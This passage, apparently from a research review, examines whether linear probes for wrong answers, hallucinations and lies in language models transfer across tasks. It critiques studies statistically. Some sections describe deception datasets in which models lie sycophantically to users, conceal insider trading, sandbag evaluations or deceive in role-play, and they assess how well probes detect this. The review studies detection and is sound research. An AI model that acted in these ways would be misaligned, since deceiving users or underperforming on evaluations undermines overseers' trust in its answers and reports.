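- report what wording, answer length and dataset identity predict without the activations, including in transfer tests;
- compute cluster scores in the original space and treat t-SNE and UMAP plots as illustrations;
- choose the layer without using the test data, or show the result for all layers.

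## Do wrong answers on different tasks shift activations the same way?

Wrong answers on different tasks mostly don't shift activations the same way, by the usual measurements. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven question sets and concluded that each task has its own direction. Several groups working in 2026 found similarly low cosines between directions from other datasets. The reason is less clear, because changing the dataset also changes the wording, the answer format and how people labelled the errors, and any of these can change the direction.

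### Seven question sets

Azizian and colleagues used answers from a Qwen, a Llama and a Phi model on seven datasets. NQ and SimpleQA contain general questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD supply a passage to read, BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP has simple arithmetic, and GSM8K has longer mathematical word problems. The models wrote their own answers, and a language model graded them against a reference. The researchers then trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the other six.

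The probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked on one another's questions, while the biology and mathematics probes transferred poorly. The TriviaQA and NQ probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and most other pairs were below 0.5. Results were similar for the other two models, at a second token position and at an earlier layer.

Azizian and colleagues call cosines below 0.5 near-orthogonal, which is a loose threshold. In this Qwen model's 3,584 dimensions, unrelated directions would typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, or within 0.1 if the activations effectively occupy only 100 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 between two tasks' directions would therefore be evidence that the tasks share something. Even two valid directions for the same task can have a cosine that low. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the difference of means in the same data and found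 a median cosine of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

The link between cosine similarity and transfer is also less certain than the reported p-value suggests. Azizian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 (p ≈ 0.00004) and describe low similarity as the cause of poor transfer. They calculate the p-value as if the 42 pairs of training and test sets were independent, but all the pairs come from the same seven probes and each cosine appears twice.

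They also trained sparse probes, which give most dimensions a weight of zero, and these performed about as well. The TriviaQA and NQ probes shared more than 30% of their dimensions, but most pairs shared less than 15%. Low overlap is hard to interpret because training selects more or less arbitrarily among dimensions that carry the same information. If two dimensions always rise and fall together, one probe can use only the first and another only the second. These probes have a cosine of 0, yet they rank every activation identically. Lee and colleagues found that the selected dimensions vary even within single datasets. When they selected dimensions on five overlapping portions of the same data, only 4 of the top 20 appeared every time.

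The most demanding test was an attempt to rebuild each task's probe from the other six. The researchers combined the six probes with weights that they fitted on the target task:

$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\theta_i .$$

The rebuilt probe performed worse than one trained freely on the target task. Unless the difference is noise, part of the best direction for that task lies outside the space spanned by the other six tasks' directions, so the seven tasks don't share a single best direction. But a mixture of shared and task-specific components would produce the same result.

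Suppose each of seven tasks has a shift made up of a component shared by all seven and an equally long component of its own. All these components are perpendicular to one another, and noise is equal in every dimension. Any two shifts then have a cosine of 0.5. The combination of six shifts that best approximates the seventh weights them equally, which averages out much of what is specific to each, and has a cosine of 0.65 with the seventh. If the seventh task's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, the combination reaches 0.87 and a probe from any one other task reaches 0.81. The combination therefore performs worse than the task's own probe even though half of every shift's squared length is shared.

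Azizian and colleagues also added all seven probes together. The sum performed about as well as a probe trained on all the data and only slightly worse than each task's own probe. They took this as further evidence that the directions don't overlap, arguing that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But directions interfere only when they conflict, and seven identical probes would add up to a probe that works just as well as each one.

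A more flexible detector only matched a linear probe when trained on six tasks and tested on a seventh. It had 16 small neural networks and a component that learned which of them to apply to each activation.

Poor transfer makes linear probes less useful for filtering out wrong answers. With an ordinary threshold, probes trained on the other tasks accepted an average of 34% of wrong answers and only 52% of right answers on a new task. With the strictest calibration method in the study, they accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right answers.

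### One shift within each dataset

A low cosine between two tasks' directions is stronger evidence that they differ if each direction is stable. Lee and colleagues tested this stability in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had the models read right and wrong answers from three datasets and recorded the activation at the last token. The datasets were TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and two collections of conversations, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial.

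Within each dataset, wrong answers mostly shift activations the same way. The difference of means alone reached an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a full probe. Adding four more dimensions raised the average to 0.891. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, differing by at most 0.002 in any condition.

Between datasets, the directions hardly resemble one another. The table gives absolute cosines between differences of means.

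| Directions compared | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and HaluEval | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| TruthfulQA and FaithDial | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.121 |
| HaluEval and FaithDial | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.075 |
| Two halves of TruthfulQA, different categories | 0.842 | 0.849 | 0.855 |

The absolute cosines between directions from different datasets average about 0.12. Random directions would average 0.013 in 4,000 dimensions, or 0.08 with 100 effective dimensions. Because absolute values omit the sign, some of the underlying cosines may be negative, in which case a direction from one dataset could rank answers in the other backwards.

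The last row shows that estimation noise explains little of the gap. Each half of TruthfulQA contains about 2,000 examples, and the average cosine between the two halves' directions is 0.849. HaluEval and FaithDial are both larger than all of TruthfulQA, so if their directions are about as reliable as TruthfulQA's, noise would lower the measured cosine between identical directions only to about 0.9. Differences in subject also explain little of the gap, because the TruthfulQA halves have similar directions despite sharing no question categories.

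Lee and colleagues infer that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, such as missing knowledge and exaggeration of the context, and that each type has its own direction. The comparison between halves of TruthfulQA doesn't support this inference, because both halves have the same question style, answer format and labelling rules. Any artefact of TruthfulQA would appear in both halves and raise the cosine similarity between their directions, just as a shared type of hallucination would.

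The three datasets differ in these respects. A language model wrote the false replies in HaluEval, while annotators produced many of FaithDial's faithful replies by editing unfaithful ones. A probe that detected rewritten text would flag hallucinations in HaluEval and faithful replies in FaithDial. A crossed design like the one described earlier would distinguish the two explanations.

Probes for the Mistral model transferred poorly even after Lee and colleagues adapted them with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset. Their average AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained on the new dataset itself. On TruthfulQA the adapted probes reached about 0.7, while *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.89 for a Qwen model's probe trained from scratch on 400 labelled examples. The models and procedures differ, but the comparison suggests that the examples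 from the first dataset may have hurt the adapted probes more than they helped.

### Answers the model writes itself

A small pilot shows that a direction can change greatly even when the dataset stays the same. Lee and colleagues had a Qwen model write its own answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions, of which 447 were factual and 370 hallucinated. When they used the difference-of-means direction from the dataset's ready-made answers to classify the model's own answers, the AUROC was 0.477, which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample of this size. That direction had a cosine of −0.095 with the direction for the model's own answers.

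Changing who wrote the answers, while keeping the questions and model the same, made the directions about as dissimilar as those from different datasets. This may be partly because the ready-made answers include right and wrong versions for each question, so their direction reflects only the answer. A model that answers each question once will be wrong more often on hard questions, so the direction for its own errors also reflects differences between questions. Noise could also account for some of the dissimilarity, since there were only 370 wrong answers.

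The pilot limits what the main experiment can show about failures. It fits CH-Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that probes trained on written errors often detected a model's own errors poorly. Even if the low cosines between ready-made datasets are real, they may be weak evidence of whether a model's own errors in trivia and in conversation have different directions. Azizian and colleagues avoided this problem by using answers the models generated.

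### Why TruthfulQA stands apart

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), the high-school biology part of MMLU, and TruthfulQA. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They averaged these differences over about 50 questions to get a direction for each benchmark. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most cosine similarities between the benchmarks' directions were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. They concluded that models have separate directions for factual knowledge and for truthfulness.

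Fifty questions are very few to estimate a direction from, and the published figures allow a rough calculation of the noise. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average difference was 11.2 times as long as the typical scatter in one dimension, or 125 when squared. Noise from 50 examples in 4,096 dimensions would contribute 4,096 ÷ 50, or about 82, of that 125. Two independent estimates of the same direction would then have a cosine of only about 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.68 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Armstrong and colleagues found the clearest separation in the Llama model and the highest single cosine in the Qwen model, as would be expected from noise alone.

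The transfer results also suggest a common direction for the two knowledge benchmarks. In the smaller Qwen model, the ARC and MMLU directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16. Yet choosing answers with the ARC direction raised accuracy on MMLU biology by 20 percentage points over choosing the model's most probable answer, while the direction computed from MMLU's own examples gave no improvement. The cosine is probably low because the estimate of the MMLU direction is poor, since some MMLU subjects have only 10 to 30 examples to compute it from.

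The paper's October 2026 revision, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, covers 12 models and four benchmarks. It now reports that directions from the knowledge benchmarks are similar and only the one from TruthfulQA is nearly orthogonal to the others. The original evidence already suggested this, since in the three smallest models the ARC direction improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 5 to 13 points, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself improved it by 38 to 45.

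TruthfulQA could produce this result because, unlike ordinary question sets, it deliberately uses questions that many people answer with a misconception. The most familiar answer is therefore often wrong. In the original five models, the most probable answer was right on only 29% to 40% of the questions. Cho and colleagues found that probes beat measures of output uncertainty by a wide margin on TruthfulQA but only tied with them on standard questions. A direction that tracks confidence could therefore separate most right answers from wrong ones on ordinary trivia, but would often favour the misconception on TruthfulQA.

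If that is the explanation, confident misconceptions and uncertain guesses are different kinds of failure inside the model. But nobody has shown this by comparing the two within one dataset. The TruthfulQA direction may also depend on the style of the answers. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. An AUROC of 0.18 means the ranking was largely reversed, but the cosine between the probes was 0.08, so their directions were nearly orthogonal rather than opposed.

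The direction from one benchmark can also fail on a benchmark with a different format. Armstrong and colleagues generated five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to pick one. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for picking a correct answer whenever the five included one. They attribute the failure to TriviaQA's longer, more varied answers, but its questions also differ from ARC's.

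### Transfer that works one way

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that probes transferred well from one task to another but not in the reverse direction. They showed a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model its own earlier answers to questions from TriviaQA and MNLI and asked whether each answer was correct. In MNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They analyzed only the neutral MNLI items, because the model rarely changed its answer on the others.

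The probes used the activation at the line break right after the answer, before the request to check it. Most predicted whether the model would then endorse the answer. Others predicted whether its new answer would be correct after it changed a wrong one. The arrows in the table point from training data to test data, and the scores are AUROCs.

| What the probe predicts | Within TriviaQA | Within MNLI | TriviaQA → MNLI | MNLI → TriviaQA | Cosine |
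|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses its answer | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.587 | 0.934 | 0.13 |
| Endorses its answer, wrong answers only | 0.958 | 0.813 | 0.573 | 0.897 | 0.14 |
| Corrects a wrong answer by changing it | 0.621 | 0.862 | 0.547 | 0.477 | 0.03 |

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a single value of 0.13 can't explain both 0.934 and 0.587. The covariance-weighted cosine depends on the test data, so it can differ between the two cases. Under the idealised formula from earlier, the first row implies a weighted cosine of about 0.69 on TriviaQA activations and 0.20 on MNLI activations.

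A simple example produces the same pattern. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks doubt about the answer on both tasks, while the second tracks doubt on TriviaQA but varies at random on MNLI. A probe trained on MNLI learns to use only the first number, so it works on both tasks. A probe trained on TriviaQA uses both numbers, and the second adds noise when the probe is applied to MNLI. A researcher who tested only the TriviaQA probe would report separate directions, even though the first number is informative on both tasks. Kumaran and colleagues interpret their result in much the same way, with the MNLI direction capturing a general signal and the TriviaQA direction adding something specific to the task.

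However, these probes predict the model's verdict on its own answers, which is often mistaken. On TriviaQA, the model judged 68% of its wrong answers correct. The results are therefore evidence of a partly shared signal for doubt rather than a shared direction for error.

The activation pattern that predicts whether the model could correct an error seems more specific to the task. The MNLI probe for successful correction scored 0.862 on its own task and 0.477 on TriviaQA. But the TriviaQA probe scored only 0.621 on its own data, so the TriviaQA activations may have contained little signal to detect.

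### How much depends on the kind of task?

Mehrafarin and Konstas come closest to separating the effect of changing the dataset from the effect of changing the kind of task. Their probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into a run without that reasoning. They used the same procedure for 25 tasks, sorted into six types of reasoning, such as arithmetic, logical and spatial. The table gives the average AUROCs.

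| Test data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, new questions | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Different task, same type of reasoning | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Different task, different type of reasoning | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Moving to another task lowered performance by 0.13 in both models even when the type of reasoning stayed the same, and changing the type as well lowered it by only another 0.05 or 0.06. If answer errors behave similarly, most of the drop between a trivia set and a mathematics set could come from the change of dataset.

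Probes trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 task pairs in each model. Arithmetic was the most isolated type in Llama, where transfer to and from the other types averaged between 0.55 and 0.63. Some of the general transfer could come from position. Activations from early in the reasoning recovered the answer more often, so a probe that detected only how far the reasoning had progressed might beat chance on many tasks.

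Probes can fail to transfer even when the task stays the same. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* trained probes on TriviaQA using activations at a token added for a true-or-false judgement, then tested them on TriviaQA using activations at the end of the text, without that token. The probes transferred in a small Gemma model, but they scored near chance in a Llama model, and none did significantly better than chance in a Qwen model. A researcher who saw the same drop between two datasets might mistake it for evidence of different kinds of failure.

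A probe can also succeed on its own dataset by detecting difficult questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared a correctness probe with predictions made from the prompt alone, including the question's subject and broad category of difficulty. Using activations improved accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. A probe that detects difficulty would transfer poorly to a dataset whose questions are hard for different reasons, even if wrong answers shift activations the same way on both datasets.

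Failed transfer shows that a probe trained on one dataset is unreliable on another until someone tests it there. Together with the failed attempt to rebuild probes, it is also good evidence that no single direction is the best detector for every task. It doesn't show that each kind of failure has its own direction, because the studies with the lowest cosines changed both the dataset and the kind of failure. A single direction could still work on every task without being the best for any of them. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset had near-random transfer, but that training on several datasets together gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.91.

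## Can a shared direction exist when probes fail to transfer?

Two failure types can share a direction even when a probe trained on either one fails on the other. Suppose type A failures shift activations by (1, 3) and type B failures shift them by (1, −3), so the cosine between the shifts is (1 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.8. If every group scatters around its average with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, a probe trained on A has an AUROC of 0.99 on A and 0.04 on B, and a probe trained on B does the reverse. But both types raise the first coordinate by 1, so the direction (1, 0) tends to rank failures above successes for both, with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe trained on equal numbers of both types finds this direction because the 3 and the −3 cancel.

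Failed transfer therefore can't rule out a shared direction. But finding one is weak evidence that the types have anything in common. A direction $w$ that raises the score of every type by the same amount has to satisfy

$$w^\top\delta_i=1,\qquad i=1,\dots,k,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the shift for type $i$. That is $k$ equations in $d$ unknowns, and a solution exists unless some of the shifts are combinations of the others. With ten types and thousands of dimensions, such a direction almost always exists, even if all ten shifts are perpendicular. It is more useful to ask how well the direction separates failures from successes, and whether it also works on a type that the researcher left out when fitting it.

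### A real case: statements with and without "not"

Bürger and colleagues found a real version of this example in 2024. In the formula given earlier, going from false to true moves affirmative statements along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$. If $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 3), these are the two shifts above. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns $t_G + t_P$, so it fails on negated ones. Earlier researchers had taken that failure as a sign that the probe had learned something that only correlates with truth in its training data. Bürger and colleagues showed that both kinds of statement share a truth direction, and that training on both recovers it.

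They also tested $t_G$ on material left out of training. A detector built from $t_G$ fitted on five topics classified statements about a sixth topic with 94% accuracy, about the same as logistic regression. On statements joined by "and" or "or", which were not in the training data, it reached 75%, against 70% for logistic regression. On 104 replies that a Llama model wrote in role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent is selling a termite-infested house, the detector reached 95% and logistic regression 79%.

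Two directions, $t_G$ and $t_P$, captured most of what these statements had in common. But true and false statements about cities remained separable after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, which suggests that some signals correlate with truth only within one topic.

### The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis

Ying and colleagues extended the argument to a wider range of material in February 2026. They propose that a model contains truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these, and may transfer badly because the domain-specific directions dominate the mixture. In their view, failed transfer shows only that a probe did not find a general direction, so researchers were wrong to infer from it that none exists.

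They began with five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level");
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C");
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor");
- ethical, in which the model judges whether a described action is wrong.

For the first four, a Gemini model wrote true claims and then altered them to make false ones. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

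Two other datasets contain less ordinary lies. One covers sycophantic lying, for which Ying and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model multiple-choice science questions to establish which answers it believed. They then repeated each question with a biography of the user, an expert who preferred a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its own answer for the user's, which it did in 8.5% of cases. Each lie was matched with an honest response in which the same user preferred the answer the model already believed, so the model agreed with the user in both cases.

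The examples of expectation-inverted lying pair true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement counts as the lie in these examples because it violates the user's expectation.

They added three existing tests in which a model has a reason to deceive: concealing insider trading, deliberately underperforming on an evaluation (sandbagging), and playing a role. This brought the number of domains to ten.

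| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five truth types | The two lying datasets | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five truth types | About 0.28 |
| All ten domains | Each of the ten | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

The measured transfer among the five truth types may be slightly too high, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the kind of probe by how well probes transferred among those types. Some false claims also came from inserting "not" into a true one, which gives a probe a cue that works in several of the datasets. But the ethical examples use a different format, in which the model's response is "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", so a common template can't explain all of the transfer.

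The result of 0.28 partly reflects how the researchers defined a lie. A probe that perfectly detected false statements would score near 0 on the expectation-inverted data, because the false statements there count as honest. If the labels had followed literal truth, the 0.28 would have been 0.72. However, probes trained on the truth types scored about 0.55 in the other direction, and they should have scored well below 0.5 if they tracked only literal truth, so the instruction to be dishonest seems to change the signal as well as the label.

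The weak transfer to sycophancy may also depend on the dataset. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, trained probes to distinguish prompts in which a user states a wrong trivia answer from those in which the user states the right one. On separate true and false statements, these probes scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth, the smallest. Pandey argues that the probes in Ying and colleagues' study overfitted to details of each task, whereas differences of means capture only what the tasks share. But Pandey's own scores came from logistic regression on the whole activation, the same kind of probe that Pandey says overfitted.

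A likelier reason is that the two studies measured different things. Pandey recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied, and labelled them by whether the user was wrong. A probe can predict those labels by detecting a false claim, whether or not the model then agrees with it. Ying and colleagues recorded activations during the model's reply, and only when it had given in to the user.

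### Isolating general and specific directions

Joint training finds a general direction but doesn't show whether specific ones also exist. Ying and colleagues looked for both with Stratified INLP, which removes general directions before searching for specific ones. The first general direction classified examples with accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few were also accurate across domains.

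They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but mostly near chance in the others.

Each domain has some signal of its own in addition to whatever it shares, but that signal may have little to do with truth. It could be a quirk of the dataset, like the topic-specific signal that Bürger and colleagues found in statements about cities. The number of directions isn't informative either, because researchers choose how many rounds to run. The main text of the paper describes removing 14 shared directions (5 from all domains, 3 from four truth types and 6 from three), while an appendix describes 22.

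Ying and colleagues looked for directions shared by some truth types but not all. They erased one type at a time with LEACE and trained new probes on the altered activations. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, as LEACE is designed to ensure. Probes for the other types were still nearly perfect on their own type, but some stopped transferring to particular domains while still working on others. Which transfers failed depended on both the erased type and the training type. If one direction carried all the shared information, erasing it should have damaged every transfer in much the same way, so these uneven failures are the paper's best evidence that different groups of domains share different information.

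A new probe's success after erasure is weaker evidence that the types are largely separate. When failures and successes are very far apart, a probe can still distinguish them after losing most of its signal. For example, if a type's groups are 6 standard deviations apart and its direction has a weighted cosine of 0.9 with the erased direction, the earlier formula gives a new probe an AUROC of 0.97.

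Ying and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to all the transfer and erasure results. It assigns each possible group of domains a capacity, which is the amount of signal shared by exactly those domains. The fit gave the most capacity to groups of three to six domains and little to a subspace common to all domains. But the model assumes that erasing one domain's signal destroys everything that domain shares with any other. Under that assumption, a subspace common to all domains could never explain a transfer that survived an erasure, so the fit had to favour smaller groups. The assumption is too strong if the domains share several directions, because LEACE removes only one direction when there are two classes.

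### One representation or a sum of several?

A direction that works in ten domains could come from a single representation of falsehood that the model uses in all of them, or it could be a sum of ten unrelated directions, each effective in its own domain. Ying and colleagues suggest in their discussion that a universal direction may be a superposition of domain-specific ones.

A probe trained jointly on all failure types can perform well whether the types share one direction or have distinct ones, especially when every domain is easy. Suppose ten types have mutually perpendicular directions, and a probe weights all ten equally. Its weighted cosine with each direction is 1 ÷ √10, or about 0.32. The table shows how well this probe would perform at different distances between failures and successes.

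| Distance between groups, in standard deviations | Type's own probe | Sum of ten perpendicular probes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 6 | Almost 1 | 0.91 |
| 8 | Almost 1 | 0.96 |

In Ying and colleagues' study, each domain's own probe had an AUROC above 0.95, and many were nearly perfect. When an AUROC is that close to 1, it is almost the same whether the groups are 6 or 8 standard deviations apart. A sum of separate directions could therefore score almost as well as a common direction. The good transfer among the five truth types is better evidence of shared structure, because it didn't need joint training. For sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, however, the joint probe is almost the only evidence of a common direction.

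The steering experiment fits the idea of a sum, though only weakly. Ying and colleagues took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as the name of another person. They then added one direction at a time to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the change in the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's. The specific directions raised the log ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio itself by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07, which reduces the ratio by about 7%.

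The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. If the general direction is partly made of the sycophancy direction, we should expect it to do some harm on factual questions. But these effects were small, and smallest on questions where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, which most need correcting. The test also favoured the specific directions, because the questions were factual and many of those directions came from factual datasets.

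### What happens when a domain is left out?

Testing a probe on a domain left out of its training distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. A probe that relies on a common representation should still work on the new domain, while one that sums unrelated directions should fail because none of them was fitted to that domain.

Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe with five-fold cross-validation, so the test examples were new but came from the same ten domains as the training examples. Azizian and colleagues instead left tasks out of training and found large drops in performance on all seven. This difference is the main reason the two papers reach opposite conclusions, because their results are similar where their designs overlap.

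| | Azizian and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Models' own answers to seven question sets | Mostly prepared statements, plus models' own responses in some deception datasets |
| Main models | 4 to 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Joint probe on tasks it was trained on | Slightly worse than each task's own probe | About as good as the best single-domain probe |
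| Joint probe on a task left out | Much worse | No test |

The sum of Azizian and colleagues' seven separate probes worked about as well as a jointly trained probe, so adding separate probes can produce something much like Ying and colleagues' general direction. Neither paper reports how a probe trained on nine of the ten truth and lying domains performs on the tenth. In the closest test, probes trained on ordinary truth types reached only about 0.6 on sycophantic lying.

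Searching for one good deception probe can bring only limited gains. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simple facts preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They varied the wording of the instruction and tested the probes on ten deception datasets. The probe trained with the standard wording had an average AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the probe that did best on a small validation sample raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797.

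The study concludes that deception comes in several forms that need different probes. The 0.797 score is somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of many probes on the test data favors probes that did well partly by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697 on a dataset in which models lie under pressure. But the study compares ready-made probes that were all trained on simple facts, so a direction that works on all ten datasets could exist even if none of these probes found it.

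### Does training on more tasks help with new ones?

A shared component predicts that performance on unseen tasks should improve as the number of training tasks grows. Suppose every pair of tasks has directions with a weighted cosine of $c$. If a researcher averages $k$ of those directions, the average has a cosine of

$$\frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

with the direction for a new task. Averaging cancels what is specific to each task and keeps what they share, so the cosine rises towards $\sqrt c$. With $c = 0.1$ and groups 2.5 standard deviations apart, a probe from one task has an AUROC of 0.57 on a new one, while an average over 40 tasks reaches 0.69. If $c$ is 0, the AUROC stays at 0.5 however many tasks the researcher adds.

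In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that probes transferred better when trained on more datasets. They collected 49 datasets, trained probes on 41 of them, and tested on the other eight, which covered three kinds of task absent from training: short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion. A logistic-regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 82% on that dataset but averaged 54% on the eight test sets, where chance is 50%. Training on all 41 datasets raised the average to 69%, and a difference-of-means probe trained on the same data averaged 70%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65%.

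Accuracy generally rose with more training tasks, but 10 examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The formula would predict this if the main obstacle is task-specific signal, which more data from the same task can't average out.

Leaving a task out of the training data hurt the probe much more on some tasks than on others. For short factual answers, adding the test dataset to the training data improved the logistic-regression probe by only 3 to 6 percentage points. For summaries, the probe gained 15 points on one dataset and 26 on the other. This suggests that errors in summaries have a large signal of their own, or that those datasets contain strong cues.

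Part of the transfer could also come from cues unrelated to truth. GPT models wrote many of the wrong answers, so a probe could work on several tasks by recognizing machine-written text rather than detecting errors. On the three sentence-completion datasets, where the wrong options came with the data, difference-of-means probes still scored 60%, 71% and 73%. Some of the shared signal therefore seems not to depend on GPT-written answers, although a model can also assign low probability to a wrong ending for reasons other than truth.

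### Removing cues from the answers

If cues in the answers stop a probe from transferring, removing them should help even with a single training dataset. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tests this with small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each model answered trivia questions, and the word "True" or "False" was then added after each answer. The probe had to predict whether the added word labelled the answer correctly, as "True" does after a correct answer and "False" does after a wrong one.

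All four combinations are equally common, so every answer is as likely to appear with a match as with a mismatch. Neither the length or style of an answer nor the added word can predict the label by itself. The researchers trained probes only on TriviaQA and tested them on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, and on HaluEval questions without the accompanying passages. The table gives AUROCs for a small neural network and two linear probes, one of which is covariance-adjusted ($w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$).

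| Model | Test set | Neural network | Covariance-adjusted linear probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Gemma | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | Not significant |
| Llama | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The neural network transferred significantly in all six settings and was the best probe in five. It also beat a conventional network trained on right and wrong answers in five of the six, even though the conventional network did better on TriviaQA itself in Gemma and Llama. This pattern would arise if the conventional network relied on cues specific to TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the difference in labels may not fully explain the better transfer.

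The researchers conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal. But their labels favour a non-linear probe for another reason. If correctness and the added word are each coded as +1 or −1, the label is their product. When an activation contains both numbers separately, matches lie at two opposite corners of a square and mismatches at the other two. As in the earlier example of no linear structure, a linear probe can't separate them, but a neural network can by learning to multiply the two numbers. The non-linear probe's advantage may therefore come from combining correctness with the added word, even if correctness lies along one direction.

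For the same reason, the balanced labels are less effective at preventing shortcuts based on length when the probe is a neural network than when it is linear. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A network could predict a match for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False", and it would be right 70% of the time without any information about correctness beyond length. The researchers raise this possibility too. A linear probe can't use length this way unless the model has already combined it with the added word, so the modest linear results are more convincing evidence of a transferable direction than the network's higher scores. The covariance-adjusted probe scored significantly above chance in all six settings.

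In Gemma, the researchers also measured how many dimensions of the activation space the transfer requires. They kept only the directions along which the activations were largest and trained new networks on what remained. Of the original 2,304 dimensions, 256 were enough to keep the AUROC on PopQA at about 0.66. It fell to 0.62 with 128, 0.58 with 64 and 0.54 with 32, and was no longer significant with 16. On HaluEval, the AUROC was still 0.73 with 64 dimensions.

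A single correctness direction can be spread over many of the dimensions that the researchers ranked, so this result doesn't mean that correctness has 256 separate directions. If the direction were spread evenly over 576 dimensions, keeping the top 64 would preserve only a third of its length. The result does show that compressing activations to a few dozen dimensions can remove most of the signal that transfers to obscure questions, with little effect on a test of more familiar ones.

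All three datasets ask for facts, so these probes were transferred between sets of recall failures, not between types of failure. The labels also mixed wrong answers with requests for clarification. When a name in a PopQA question was ambiguous, the models often asked which person or thing it referred to, and the automatic marking counted this as a wrong answer. These requests made up 22% of Llama's PopQA responses and 16% of Qwen's, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA. Some of the lost transfer may therefore come from a kind of response that was rare in the probes' training data.

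## Do kinds of hallucination form separate clusters?

Researchers can also sort errors by what seems to cause them, regardless of task. Several groups have done this for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, and report types that differ inside the model. The most consistent finding is that errors made without knowledge or confidence differ internally from correct answers, while confident errors largely overlap with them. The evidence that hallucinations form distinct clusters is much weaker, because most of it would look the same if they varied smoothly from confident to uncertain.

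### Three proposed types

Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, proposed three types of hallucination based on how a model's token embeddings cluster. When the context gives too little information, the output drifts towards common, generic words near the centre of the embeddings. When the context is ambiguous, the model can commit to a cluster of words that fits the wrong meaning. When the prompt combines ideas in a way that was absent from the training data, no cluster fits, which Korun calls a coverage gap.

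Korun measured embeddings in 11 models but didn't test any hallucinations. He used k-means to sort each model's tokens into 40 groups. On average, tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the centre of their own group and 0.29 with the other centres, which Korun takes as evidence that the clusters are real. But k-means assigns each token to the group with the nearest centre, so it would produce a gap like this even from a single round cloud of points. Pairs of tokens within a group were often not significantly more alike than other pairs.

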